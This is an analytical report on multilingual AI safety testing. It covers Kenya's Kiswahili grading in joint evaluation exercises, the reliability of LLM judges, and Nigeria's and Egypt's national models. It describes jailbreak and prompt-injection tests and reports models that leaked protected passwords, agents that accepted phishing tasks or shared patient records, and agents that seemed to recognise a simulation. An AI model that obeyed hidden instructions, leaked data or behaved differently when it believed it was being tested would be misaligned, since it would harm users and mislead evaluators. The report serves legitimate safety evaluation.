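President William Ruto had created the envoy's post in March of that year. In an admiring essay, *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku writes that Thigo's office belongs to both the President's office and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, and credits it with much of Kenya's influence. The office probably explains why Kenya has a seat and other African countries don't. But its main work is diplomacy, while testing models takes linguists, engineers and servers. AI4D noted in 2025 that all the other members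 had set up a dedicated AI safety institute. The reports on the joint exercises credit their Kiswahili chapters to "Kenya AISI", short for AI safety institute, but Kenya does not appear to have founded an institution of that name.

It also does not appear to publish the testing team's size, budget or computing power. The exercise reports list contributors without their employers, but the order of the names suggests a Kenyan team of four. At least two of them have jobs elsewhere. Michael Michie runs the company EverseTech, and *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) lists Stephanie Kasaon at DAIvolve Technologies and Action Lab. Other members also use outsiders. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names five organisations whose researchers helped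 Australia. A small team with other jobs can grade answers for an exercise, but it would struggle to test every new model that reaches Kenya.

Kenya needed little computing power for the exercises because Singapore ran the models and sent out the answers for grading. Australia and Japan ran some of the multilingual tests themselves, and France and South Korea ran variations of the later tests on agents. In The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, Michie describes Kenya's computing and cloud capacity as underfunded. The government has not fully worked out how to pay for its AI strategy, which would cost about $1.18 billion.

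| Exercise | Leaders | What they tested | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model, as a trial of joint testing | Not among the leaders |
| Multilingual, up to February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Grading and analysis in Kiswahili |
| Agents | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Two models with tools in nine languages | Ten new fraud tasks, and grading and analysis in Kiswahili |

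The pilot took place before the San Francisco meeting, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Kenya's contribution grew between the next two exercises, from grading other people's prompts to writing some of its own.

### The multilingual exercise

The main aim of the multilingual exercise was to learn how to test safety in many languages at once. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The Network chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts using software and human translators, and native speakers checked the translations.

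A full set had 699 prompts per language. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks and prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by asking it to reveal a password it should protect. Another 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models, and a third LLM judged the responses. Annotators from the participating countries then checked the judge's labels, and the human label counted when the two differed.

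The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that annotators considered safe and relevant. A refusal can be acceptable, and so can a helpful answer that enables no harm. Requiring relevance should keep nonsense from counting as safe. This matters because garbled answers make some models look safer in African languages than they are. But for every type of harm except jailbreaks, the specific criteria cover only whether an answer endorses, enables or encourages the harm. A garbled answer does none of these, so an annotator who followed those criteria literally could have accepted some nonsense.

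On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. The better model scored above 80% in every language and the other scored above 60%, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Both models did best on intellectual property in most languages and worst on jailbreaks. On privacy, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other, so it was not always the safest language.

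The gap between the two models stood out in Kiswahili, where they differed widely in most categories, by up to 31 points. On jailbreaks, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean. A Kenyan company choosing between the two would therefore want to know which is safer in Kiswahili. The report does not disclose this, but the company could find out, because anyone can download both models and Singapore has published the prompts in its testing tool, Moonshot.

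In several languages, models also warned the user but helped anyway. In Kiswahili, a model answered a request for illegal instructions with some of the steps before explaining that the act was against the law. Another response included a promise not to reveal a secret word, followed by the word itself. The French annotators saw the same mistake when a model refused to give the password but "reminded" the user that it wasn't "Delta012", the actual password. A test that only searches for refusals would count all of these responses as safe.

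Other Kiswahili answers repeated the prompt, answered a different question, or were partly or wholly in English. These problems were more common in Kiswahili than in English.

### How far the results reach

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested each language in a single run, apart from a few repeats in English and Japanese that gave similar results. Even if the grading were perfect, a score of 50% on 251 prompts would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That could easily explain a difference of four or five points between Kiswahili and Korean, but not a 31-point gap between two models.

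The prompts were mostly translations, and they often kept their foreign settings. Some privacy prompts came from a Japanese dataset, so Telugu speakers had to judge an answer about whether a resident of Yokohama was someone's biological parent. Kiswahili speakers presumably graded the same prompts. The model might have behaved differently if asked about a neighbour in Kisumu. TukaBench adapted standard prompts to African settings, and its versions drew harmful answers from GPT-5.2 about four times as often as the originals did. The Kiswahili scores may therefore be too favourable.

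The jailbreak results, by contrast, could understate how well the models would do in a normal chatbot, where the developer's instructions are separate from the user's message. The exercise put both into one block of text, which made it harder for the models to tell which instructions should take priority. A bank that keeps them separate might get better results than 50%, though it would need to test this in Kiswahili.

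Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. This probably affects comparisons between languages more than those between the two models, because the same people graded both models' Kiswahili answers.

The models are also old. The report lists both at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 27B but looks too small for Mistral Large. Gemma 2 27B scored well below its successor, Gemma 3, in African languages on AfroBench-Lite. The full report came out in 2026, about a year after the tests, so the scores are a poor guide to the models Kenyan ministries can buy now.

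### Can a language model grade Kiswahili?

The discrepancy rate, the share of answers on which the LLM judge and the human annotators disagreed, was above 5% in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Kiswahili was not among the six, so its rate was at most about 5%.

That sounds reassuring, but the rate says little about whether the judge catches bad answers. Japan's institute published its full counts for 400 prompts per model:

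| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Disagreement about acceptability | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Acceptable refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

For the second model, the judge and the annotators agreed on more than 95% of the answers, yet the judge missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones. Most answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved nearly everything would agree with the annotators nearly all the time. High agreement in Kiswahili could hide the same problem. A tester would need to know what share of the unacceptable answers the judge caught, which Vij and colleagues don't report for Kiswahili.

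The Kenyan annotators' notes give other reasons to doubt the judge. It recorded no refusal for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Yet overall, it counted significantly more refusals than the annotators did, and it also rejected some safe answers. Errors in both directions can partly cancel out in a total, so even a roughly correct refusal rate would not show that the judge interpreted the answers correctly.

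Japan's institute pointed out that the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each answer. This may also partly explain the low discrepancy. People who see "acceptable" next to a doubtful answer may be more inclined to accept it, which would make the judge look more reliable than it was.

### The agent exercise

An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools, such as reading a file, sending an email or transferring money. An unsafe agent can do harm that a chatbot could only describe. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network tested two models as agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The United Kingdom led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

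Each agent received a task and a choice of tools. It wrote down its reasoning, called a tool and read the result, and repeated these steps until it gave a final answer. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. Two other models and human annotators then graded the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

The testing used three kinds of task, each with its own definition of a pass. If the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent had to refuse outright. If the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the original request. Other harmless requests contained a risk, such as a password in a file of tweets that the agent was supposed to post. The agent could pass these by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do.

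Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the tools for them, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. These were the only tasks that a participant wrote for the exercise, and they made up roughly an eighth of the fraud tasks. Locally written tasks are useful because tasks from elsewhere may not reflect local fraud. One of the exercise's tasks asks the agent to invent an identity and apply for an American Social Security number. Kenyan fraudsters would probably be more interested in M-Pesa, a mobile-money service with 34 million customers in the country. The report describes Kenya's tasks only briefly, and it is not clear whether any of them involved M-Pesa.

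These are the human grades for Kiswahili, with the grades that Japan's annotators gave the same tasks in English:

| Kind of task | Number | Model A, Kiswahili | Model A, English | Model B, Kiswahili | Model B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 33% | 49% | 13% | 33% |
| Hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 8% |
| Harmless request with a risk | 25 | 72% | 68% | 28% | 28% |
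| All tasks | 156 | 51% | about 56% | 20% | about 26% |

Model A is a larger closed model, and Model B is a smaller open-weight one. Japan's institute warned that its labels for the models might not match those in the main report. But Australia's figures for the English tasks are almost identical, so the comparison is probably sound.

Both models refused harmful requests less often in Kiswahili than in English. Model B refused none of the 29 requests for sensitive information. This is the clearest evidence in the exercise that safety training carries over poorly to Kiswahili.

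Kiswahili's apparent advantage on hidden instructions is much less believable. It comes partly from 13 fraud tasks. Model A passed all of them in Kiswahili, but only about four in English and three in Japanese, and the Korean annotators saw neither model resist this kind of attack. A model is unlikely to resist hidden instructions in just one language. More likely, translation broke some of the attacks, or the Kenyan annotators applied the pass rule differently. Without those 13 tasks, Model A's overall pass rate in Kiswahili would be 46% instead of 51%.

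An agent can fail a task without doing harm. On the harmless tasks that carried a risk, agents also failed if they couldn't use the tools properly, sometimes because translation had changed a name in the task but not in the tool. In Kiswahili, many of the failures on sensitive information came from technical problems such as missing files. A low pass rate therefore reflects both unsafe and incompetent behaviour. If developers fix the incompetence first, an agent that failed to send a stolen file because of a wrong path might then send it.

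According to the annotators' notes, Model B often accepted tasks involving impersonation or phishing. It replied in the language of the task only 74% of the time, usually switching to English otherwise. It also asked for more information when it should have refused, which made it hard for the annotators to tell whether it was complying. Model A always kept to Kiswahili and was usually more careful, but it agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. A Kenyan hospital that connected such an agent to its records could break data-protection law if the agent acted on one plausible email.

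Seah and colleagues also noticed agents that seemed to know they were in a simulation. The agent that applied for the Social Security number added a warning about using "such simulations responsibly". If an agent commits fraud because it thinks the fraud isn't real, the test may exaggerate the danger. An attacker could also persuade an agent that a real task is only a simulation.

### Worse than always answering "fail"

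The judges did much worse on agents than on chatbots. In Kiswahili, the larger judge disagreed with the human annotators on 37.7% of runs and the smaller one on 41.6%, among the highest rates for any language. The smaller judge's developer claims support only for English.

The Kenyan annotators passed 110 of the 312 runs, so a program that labelled every run "fail" would have disagreed with them about 36% of the time. Both judges disagreed with the annotators more often than that.

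The mistakes were also dangerous. On fraud, the annotators passed only 12 of Model B's 77 runs, and the smaller judge's verdicts differed from theirs on 41. Even if the judge wrongly failed all 12 of those runs, it must have passed at least 29 of the 65 that the annotators did not pass. An organisation that relied on this judge would have missed at least 44% of the agent's failures.

Part of the increase since the multilingual exercise may come from better grading. Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet this time so they wouldn't influence the annotators. But the tasks were also harder and the judges were different, so the exercises can't show how much this change mattered.

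Newer judges may be better. Reviewers mostly agreed with AfriGuard's judge, for example, but it graded single answers, which is easier than following an agent through a series of tool calls. Before using any judge on agents in Kiswahili, a Kenyan tester should have people grade a few hundred runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then count how many of the failures the judge caught.

### Since the agent exercise

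The Network has since turned from joint tests to shared guidance. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document gives outside evaluators guidance on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and recording what happened. The Network's next topic is agents.

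Singapore, Canada and France each published a post on an open question in testing. France's is probably the most useful to Kenya, because it deals with evaluators who have little time, money or model access. It advises them to first identify the decision a test will inform, then begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. For a Kenyan health ministry, this could mean asking a model 200 questions in Kiswahili before signing a contract, and running a larger study only if the answers look worrying. Canada argued for as much openness as possible about methods and results, except where details could help attackers. By that standard, the Network could reasonably have named the models behind the Kiswahili scores, since both models had been public for months.

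Kenya has mostly worked through agreements with other governments and companies. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy* mentions a partnership with the United Kingdom on AI safety. In September 2026 Thigo announced that Kenya was preparing a declaration on AI safety cooperation with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom, and Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports a particular focus on protecting children. Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026) reports that Ruto also joined leaders and representatives from 20 countries in calling for stronger international oversight of advanced AI.

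The joint declaration with Anthropic came a day after that call, on 22 September. It could matter more for testing because it covers "AI safety and evaluation". Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic* (2026) traces it to talks that Thigo opened in June. The declaration is meant to make frontier AI reflect Kenya's languages and institutions, and KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* adds that it should strengthen Kenya's capacity to take part in evaluation. But Whitehead reports no funding, computing power, tools or timetable. If Anthropic does train Kenyan evaluators, they will also need support from elsewhere, because a team that depends on one company for skills and access would find it awkward to publish bad results about that company's model.

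Kenya still has no testing institute. The Cabinet set up a committee on AI in June 2026, and the draft AI policy proposes a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat and technical working groups, as CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. All of these bodies would coordinate or advise, though one of the working groups could take on testing if the government gave it staff and money.

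### What membership gives Kenya

The most concrete benefit of Kenya's participation was the inclusion of Kiswahili in the tests. Each country brought its own native speakers, so without Kenya the Network would probably have tested no African language. Kenya also gained people experienced in grading models, a public set of Kiswahili prompts and an open-source tool for running them. It could use all three to test current models without waiting for the next joint exercise. Most of the expense would be the annotators' time, since running 699 prompts through a commercial model costs very little.

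Membership also gives Kenya a say in how other governments test. Its annotators recommended more Kiswahili speakers, better-calibrated judges and more tasks with tools. In the agent exercise, Singapore acted on earlier complaints from participants by using two judges and adding labels for garbled and mixed-language answers. This influence is slow, but it matters beyond Kenya because a test method that doesn't distinguish refusals from nonsense in Kiswahili will have the same problem in Hausa.

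The Network has not tested the newest models before release, at least in the exercises Kenya joined. The multilingual exercise used models that anyone could download. The Eastleigh Voice's *Why Kenyans should care as the US tests AI tools* describes a US request to Google, Microsoft and xAI for unreleased models, which affects Kenya only indirectly. Kenya has announced no such arrangement, and its agreement with Anthropic doesn't mention one. As far as is publicly known, Kenyan evaluators get new models when the public does.

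For some dangers that may not matter much. If American testers find that a model helps people make a biological weapon, the company will presumably fix the problem for users in Nairobi too. But American testers have little reason to check whether the model shares patient records when someone asks in Kiswahili, so that problem could remain after release.

The exercises also covered only some of the risks that Kenyans face. None of the five harm categories in the multilingual exercise included wrong medical advice, which is the main worry in clinics. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm where institutions are weak. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and a medical translator that fails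 in a language nobody tested. Two members of the apparent Kenyan testing team, Kasaon and Michie, helped to write the paper by Ireri and colleagues, which warns that a result from one setting may not hold in another with different infrastructure and social norms.

Translating a test into Kiswahili addresses only the language part of that problem. To find out whether an agent is safe in a Kenyan county hospital, testers would also have to reproduce the hospital's record system, its unreliable connection and its staff's use of a shared login. Singapore's post for the Network recommends testing whole systems in realistic conditions, but that requires cooperation from the hospital and the supplier, which no other government can arrange for Kenya.

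## National language models in Nigeria and Egypt

Nigeria and Egypt each have a national language model, so their ministries can run any test they like without asking a foreign company for access. Nigeria's Atlas is adapted from Meta's Llama 3, and Egypt's Karnak is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3. In the most detailed safety test of Karnak, about a fifth of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe or doubtful. The company that built Atlas reports no safety test.

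### Atlas

The Nigerian company Awarri built Atlas, officially N-ATLAS, with the federal communications ministry. THISDAY's *FMCIDE and Awarri Launch N-ATLAS, Multilingual Open-Source AI Model at UNGA80* (2025) reports that they launched it in September 2025, alongside the United Nations General Assembly in New York. It consists of a text model and four speech-recognition models, for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Nigeria has more than 500 languages, according to *N-ATLAS*, a page from NCAIR, the national AI centre.

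The text model has 8 billion parameters. Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the documentation published with the model, reports about 392 million tokens of training data, made up of 318,000 sample requests with answers in English and 200,000 in each of the three Nigerian languages. Awarri took the samples from public datasets and Nigerian news sites, and translated many of them with Google Translate and OpenAI's models. People then checked the translations.

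Awarri lists chatbots, teaching and government services as possible uses but names no service that runs on Atlas. The licence is free only for projects with up to 1,000 users in any 30 days. A state health programme would exceed that limit almost immediately and need to negotiate a commercial licence with Awarri and the ministry. Hugging Face counted 259 downloads of the text model in one month, which suggests few developers were using it.

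Awarri had people rate the model's answers out of 5. The overall scores were 4.21 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. Hausa scored 1.11 for bias and fairness, which is close to the worst possible result if 5 is the best score there, as it seems to be for the other criteria. The Hausa scores come from only 140 ratings. The documentation mentions "some bias issues" without describing them.

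Ajayi (2025), in *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?*, ran Atlas on AfroBench-Lite and compared it with Llama 3 8B. The paper did not include a frontier model, but GPT-4.1's published scores on the same benchmark allow a rough comparison. The first three columns of figures are averages over Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, while GPT-4.1's scores are averages over 14 African languages.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Atlas | Atlas, with worked examples in the prompt | GPT-4.1 |
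|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 16.8 | 31.2 | 63.4 | 84.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 34.1 | 68.6 | 77.2 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 37.4 | 40.2 | 46.2 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 23.0 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Knowledge questions | 28.5 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 22.0 | 30.0 | 35.3 | 59.9 |
| Average | 27.0 | 40.4 | 50.6 | 70.3 |

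Awarri's training helped. Atlas also translated much better than Llama, which sometimes repeated one phrase over and over. But even with examples in the prompt, Atlas scored about 20 points lower than a frontier model from early 2025. A ministry could consider Atlas for sorting Hausa messages by topic, but it would be a poor choice for answering medical questions, since it scored 37% on knowledge questions where guessing would score about 25%.

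One of the maths questions shows why evaluators need to check the test questions as well as the scores. In English, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes 540 metres. Atlas answered 1,260 in fluent Igbo, using seven days a week instead of three. In Hausa it answered 180, which Ajayi also treats as a mistake. But in the Hausa version of the question, the man runs 60 metres three times a week, so 180 is correct. The translator apparently left out the three sprints.

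### Karnak

The Applied Innovation Center, part of Egypt's communications ministry, built Karnak from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, according to the center's documentation, *Karnak*. The developers added layers, bringing the model to about 40 billion parameters, and changed how it splits Arabic words into tokens. They then trained it on more text and finally on sample requests with answers. The documentation doesn't give the amount of training data or any test results. Telecompaper's *Egyptian government launches pilot version of Karnak Chat* describes the data as a large collection of documents published in Egypt and the Arab world.

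Karnak is already in use. *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), from ITIDA, the state's IT industry agency, announced the model in February along with two products that run on it. SIA tutors high school students in Arabic and Egyptian history, and the other product helps citizens and small businesses with laws and regulations. The OECD reports that public bodies also use Karnak to process documents. In August 2026 the ministry opened a pilot of Karnak Chat, a public chatbot. MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM* reports that it is free on the web and as an Android app.

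ITIDA calls Karnak the highest-ranking Arabic model in its size class but doesn't name the ranking. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the paper on a rival Qatari model, partly supports this claim. It compares ten open-weight models, and Karnak came first on all three tests of knowledge in Arabic. Karnak got 77.8% on the Arabic part of MMMLU, nearly eight points above the next model. It also came first on knowledge questions in Egyptian Arabic, but it came last, with 61.6%, on a test of everyday common sense in the same dialect.

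The paper includes no closed frontier model. For a rough comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a related test in 42 languages.

Karnak also had the lowest overall safety score of the nine models in the paper's safety comparison, but the scores ranged only from 68.7 to 74.0, so the ranking means little.

### A safety test in six kinds of Arabic

The strongest evidence about Karnak's safety comes from Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, whose lead developer works at a company in Cairo. They collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and used Google's Gemini to translate each into Egyptian, Saudi, Syrian, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Guardrail models then graded the answers. These are the shares of answers graded unsafe, over all six varieties:

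| Grader | Karnak | Fanar 2 (Qatar) | ALLaM 2 (Saudi Arabia) | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, counting doubtful answers as unsafe | 19.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 65.3% |
| PolyGuard | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 59.0% |

Karnak is the least safe of the three models according to the first two graders and the safest according to PolyGuard. Abdelnasser and colleagues had people label 1,440 of the answers, which resolves the disagreement. PolyGuard flagged only 6.7% of the answers that people considered unsafe, so a buyer who relied on it alone would wrongly choose Karnak as the safest model.

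Karnak gave unsafe responses more often in everyday Arabic than in Standard Arabic. With every type of harm weighted equally, the unsafe share of its responses rose from 21.5% in Standard Arabic to 24.8% in Egyptian and 26.6% in Lebanese. For mass-casualty weapons, it rose from 42.9% in Standard Arabic to 50.6% in Egyptian. For suicide and self-harm, it was 17.3% in Egyptian, which matters because the model also tutors teenagers. The researchers tested the downloadable model, but the ministry may have added filters to SIA and Karnak Chat.

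Almost all the answers were in Standard Arabic, even when the prompts were not. The three models gave 1,440 labelled answers, 240 of them to Egyptian prompts, but only four answers were in Egyptian Arabic. Egyptians who read formal Arabic can cope with this, but others may struggle. The ministry also presents Karnak as able to write the colloquial language.

Abdelnasser and colleagues dropped one category, bad medical, legal and financial advice, from the standard list of harms because guardrail models can't grade it reliably. Karnak's legal assistant is most likely to harm someone through bad advice, for example by giving a shopkeeper the wrong deadline for a licence.

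### Why an adapted model needs its own safety tests

A language model uses the same parameters to write Arabic and to refuse requests, and further training changes them all to make the answers in the new data more likely. If nearly all of Atlas's 918,000 training examples pair a request with a helpful answer, the training will push the model towards answering rather than refusing. Awarri also filtered out toxic content, which is a sensible precaution but may have removed examples of a model refusing a harmful request.

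Atlas may have had no refusals to lose. Meta publishes Llama 3 8B both as a raw text predictor and as a chat model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and Awarri doesn't say which version it used. Ajayi assumed it was the chat model but tested both because of this uncertainty.

Atlas has also lost some of the accidental safety that comes from not understanding harmful requests. When Ajayi gave Llama 3 a maths problem in Yoruba, it wrote "whatever that means" for two of the words, while Atlas solved the problem correctly. It is unknown whether Atlas would refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, and Llama's safety results can't show whether it would.

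The results for Arabic models show that adaptation can make a model safer or less safe. Karnak's unsafe share in Standard Arabic was 21.5%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer general-purpose model from Alibaba. The difference may not come from Egypt's training, because Karnak started from an older Qwen3 model that none of these studies tested. The Applied Innovation Center could find out by giving Karnak and that older model the same 8,270 prompts.

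Fanar allows a cleaner comparison because its developers and Google trained the same Gemma base model in different ways. *Fanar 2.0* reports that the Qatari version resisted jailbreaks better than Google's (59.7 against 48.0) but scored lower on general safety tests (86.5 against 92.8). *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) found that Fanar gave unsafe answers to only 1% of 500 harmful prompts and concluded that adapting a model to Arabic does not necessarily weaken its safety. That conclusion is fair for Fanar, whose developers used 280,000 pairs of better and worse answers to shape its behaviour and also built a guardrail. However, Karnak's documentation mentions neither step, and Awarri lists training on human feedback as future work.

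### Buying or building

A government can get far better language and reasoning capabilities immediately by buying access to a frontier model, but it keeps control of the data and the model if it builds its own. The OECD describes the choice in roughly these terms and doubts that either option alone would work for most countries.

Buying access to an existing model is cheap at first. In the study of Rwandan health workers' questions, an answer in Kinyarwanda cost 0.44 cents, so a million answers would cost about $4,400. A national model needs engineers and servers before anyone uses it, and the servers cost money even when few people do. Ajayi warns that the public demonstration of Atlas may go offline at times because of the cost of running it. Owning a model becomes attractive when a service has many users and a small model is good enough for the task.

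Data control is the best argument for building a national model. Karnak can run in a data centre in Egypt, so a citizen's question about a divorce or a tax debt need not leave the country. But a government could get the same benefit by downloading an existing model and running it on the same servers. Either way, it also has to control the servers. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told a meeting in India that some North African countries had built data centres and then handed their management to outside companies, iAfrica reports.

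Both national models only partly reduce dependence on foreign companies. Atlas was built from an American model and trained partly on translations by Google's and OpenAI's systems. Karnak was built from a Chinese model, and The Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt committed to accelerating emerging technologies* reports talks about offering it through Microsoft's cloud platforms in Egypt. Adeola Bojuwoye of the nonprofit Digital Impact Alliance told reporters that Awarri had not disclosed the infrastructure behind its project, which makes its dependence on Western companies hard to measure.

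Meta and Alibaba can't take back a model that Nigeria or Egypt has already downloaded, but both countries will depend on outside developers again for the next version. Egypt will presumably want a newer base than Qwen3. It will then need a developer that still releases good models for free, and it will have to repeat both the training and the safety tests.

Frontier models are ahead of national models in language quality, but a buyer can't assume that they are safe in the local language. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 801 prompts that people wrote in Standard Arabic to trick them. Most of the models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts. These models are old now, but the result is a good reason to test purchased models as well as national ones.

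Egypt also has a regional alternative. Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents* describes six open models, ranging from 900 million to 375 billion parameters, trained on dialects from the Gulf to North Africa. The developers report that the largest matches the best open models at understanding Arabic, and are publishing their 24 benchmarks. If Egyptian testers found the same for Egyptian Arabic, Egypt would have much less reason to maintain a separate 40-billion-parameter model. Nigeria has no comparable alternative for Hausa or Igbo.

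Tanzania is also building a Swahili language model. TanzaniaInvest reports that a deputy minister described the project in Seoul in October 2026 as having begun, although an earlier budget speech had said it was in its final stages.

### Data and narrow tools

The OECD argues that value often comes from applications rather than from frontier models. In farming, for example, it puts more weight on soil and weather data, affordable services and advice through people farmers already trust. It bases this conclusion on a workshop in Nairobi, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement. Nigeria's government largely agrees. It considers training a frontier-scale model too expensive and emphasizes curated data and models for particular fields such as health and law.

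Small single-task models did best on the full AfroBench. Atlas doubled Llama's score for sorting texts by topic with 392 million tokens of data, a fairly small amount. The 600,000 examples in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba may be more useful than Atlas itself, because Awarri could use them to adapt a better base model next year as Atlas ages.

Egypt is pursuing both approaches. The centre that built Karnak also built BelMasry, a free service that turns Egyptian speech into text, reads text aloud and translates between Arabic and 50 other languages, according to iAfrica's *Egypt Launches BelMasry, a Free State-Built AI Platform for Egyptian Colloquial Arabic*. Sada El-Balad's *ذكاء اصطناعي بالمصري.. 6 تطبيقات وحلول في خدمة المواطن* lists other tools, including one that writes up court records from speech and one that looks for early signs of diabetic eye disease.

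Like the tuberculosis screening in Chad, these tools are much easier to test than a chatbot, since a court clerk can compare a transcript with the recording. But a ministry needs a new narrow tool for each task, while a general model can help with tasks that no ministry thought of. Building Karnak also gave Egypt engineers who understand such models, and some could become good testers.

### Full access, few testers

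Owning the model removes the obstacles that testers of commercial models face. Egypt's ministry can test each new version of Karnak before releasing it and keep the old one running until testing is finished. It can also compare the model with its Qwen3 base and examine the parameters directly. Rwanda would need Anthropic's agreement to do any of this with Claude.

None of that provides people to read the answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues needed two experts to label each of their 1,440 answers and a third to settle disagreements. Without this work, the PolyGuard scores would have looked as credible as the others. Nigeria already has suitable questions in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba from AfriGuard and TukaBench, but it would still need native speakers to grade the answers and specialists to write questions for the fields where it wants to use Atlas. Egypt would need lawyers to check what the legal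 assistant tells shopkeepers.

Ownership also gives a government less reason to look for faults. A health ministry that is about to pay OpenAI benefits from finding a problem before it signs. Egypt's communications ministry built Karnak, promotes it and runs the chatbot, so a bad score would embarrass the ministry that would have to publish it. Similarly, the Nigerian ministry that launched Atlas leads its oversight, and Awarri maintains the model. The licence requires users to report the model's accuracy, bias and limitations openly, but neither the ministry nor Awarri promises to publish a safety test of its own.

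## Proposals for who should test, and what

The ministries behind Karnak and Atlas would not be reliable as the only testers of their own models, and neither would a company such as OpenAI. Researchers and officials have proposed that testing be done by developers, national institutes, groups of countries, governments as customers, or existing regulators. They also disagree about what to test for. African researchers tend to prioritize fraud, election manipulation and poor performance in local languages, while frontier laboratories and government institutes put much of their effort into catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

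### Developers

The simplest rule would be that a company tests its model in every language it sells the model in. The company can always test before release and retrain a model that fails. It also needs to test only once, while separate ministries might each pay for the same test. The cost would be small for a large company. AfriGuard needed three annotators and a coordinator per language, so covering the 15 African languages with the best test material would take about 60 people.

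Companies currently do much less. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes safety work in languages other than English as often later and less thorough, with translated data, fewer raters and less red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Governments rarely require more. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that 47 had some policy on AI and cultural or linguistic diversity. Most of these policies encourage such diversity but don't require developers to test for it.

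The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments come closest to a general promise. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed them in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. The companies agreed to evaluate their models' multilingual abilities and to work with local groups on tests for under-represented languages. Fortune (2026) described the commitments as voluntary. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), the companies will test "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and can choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems.

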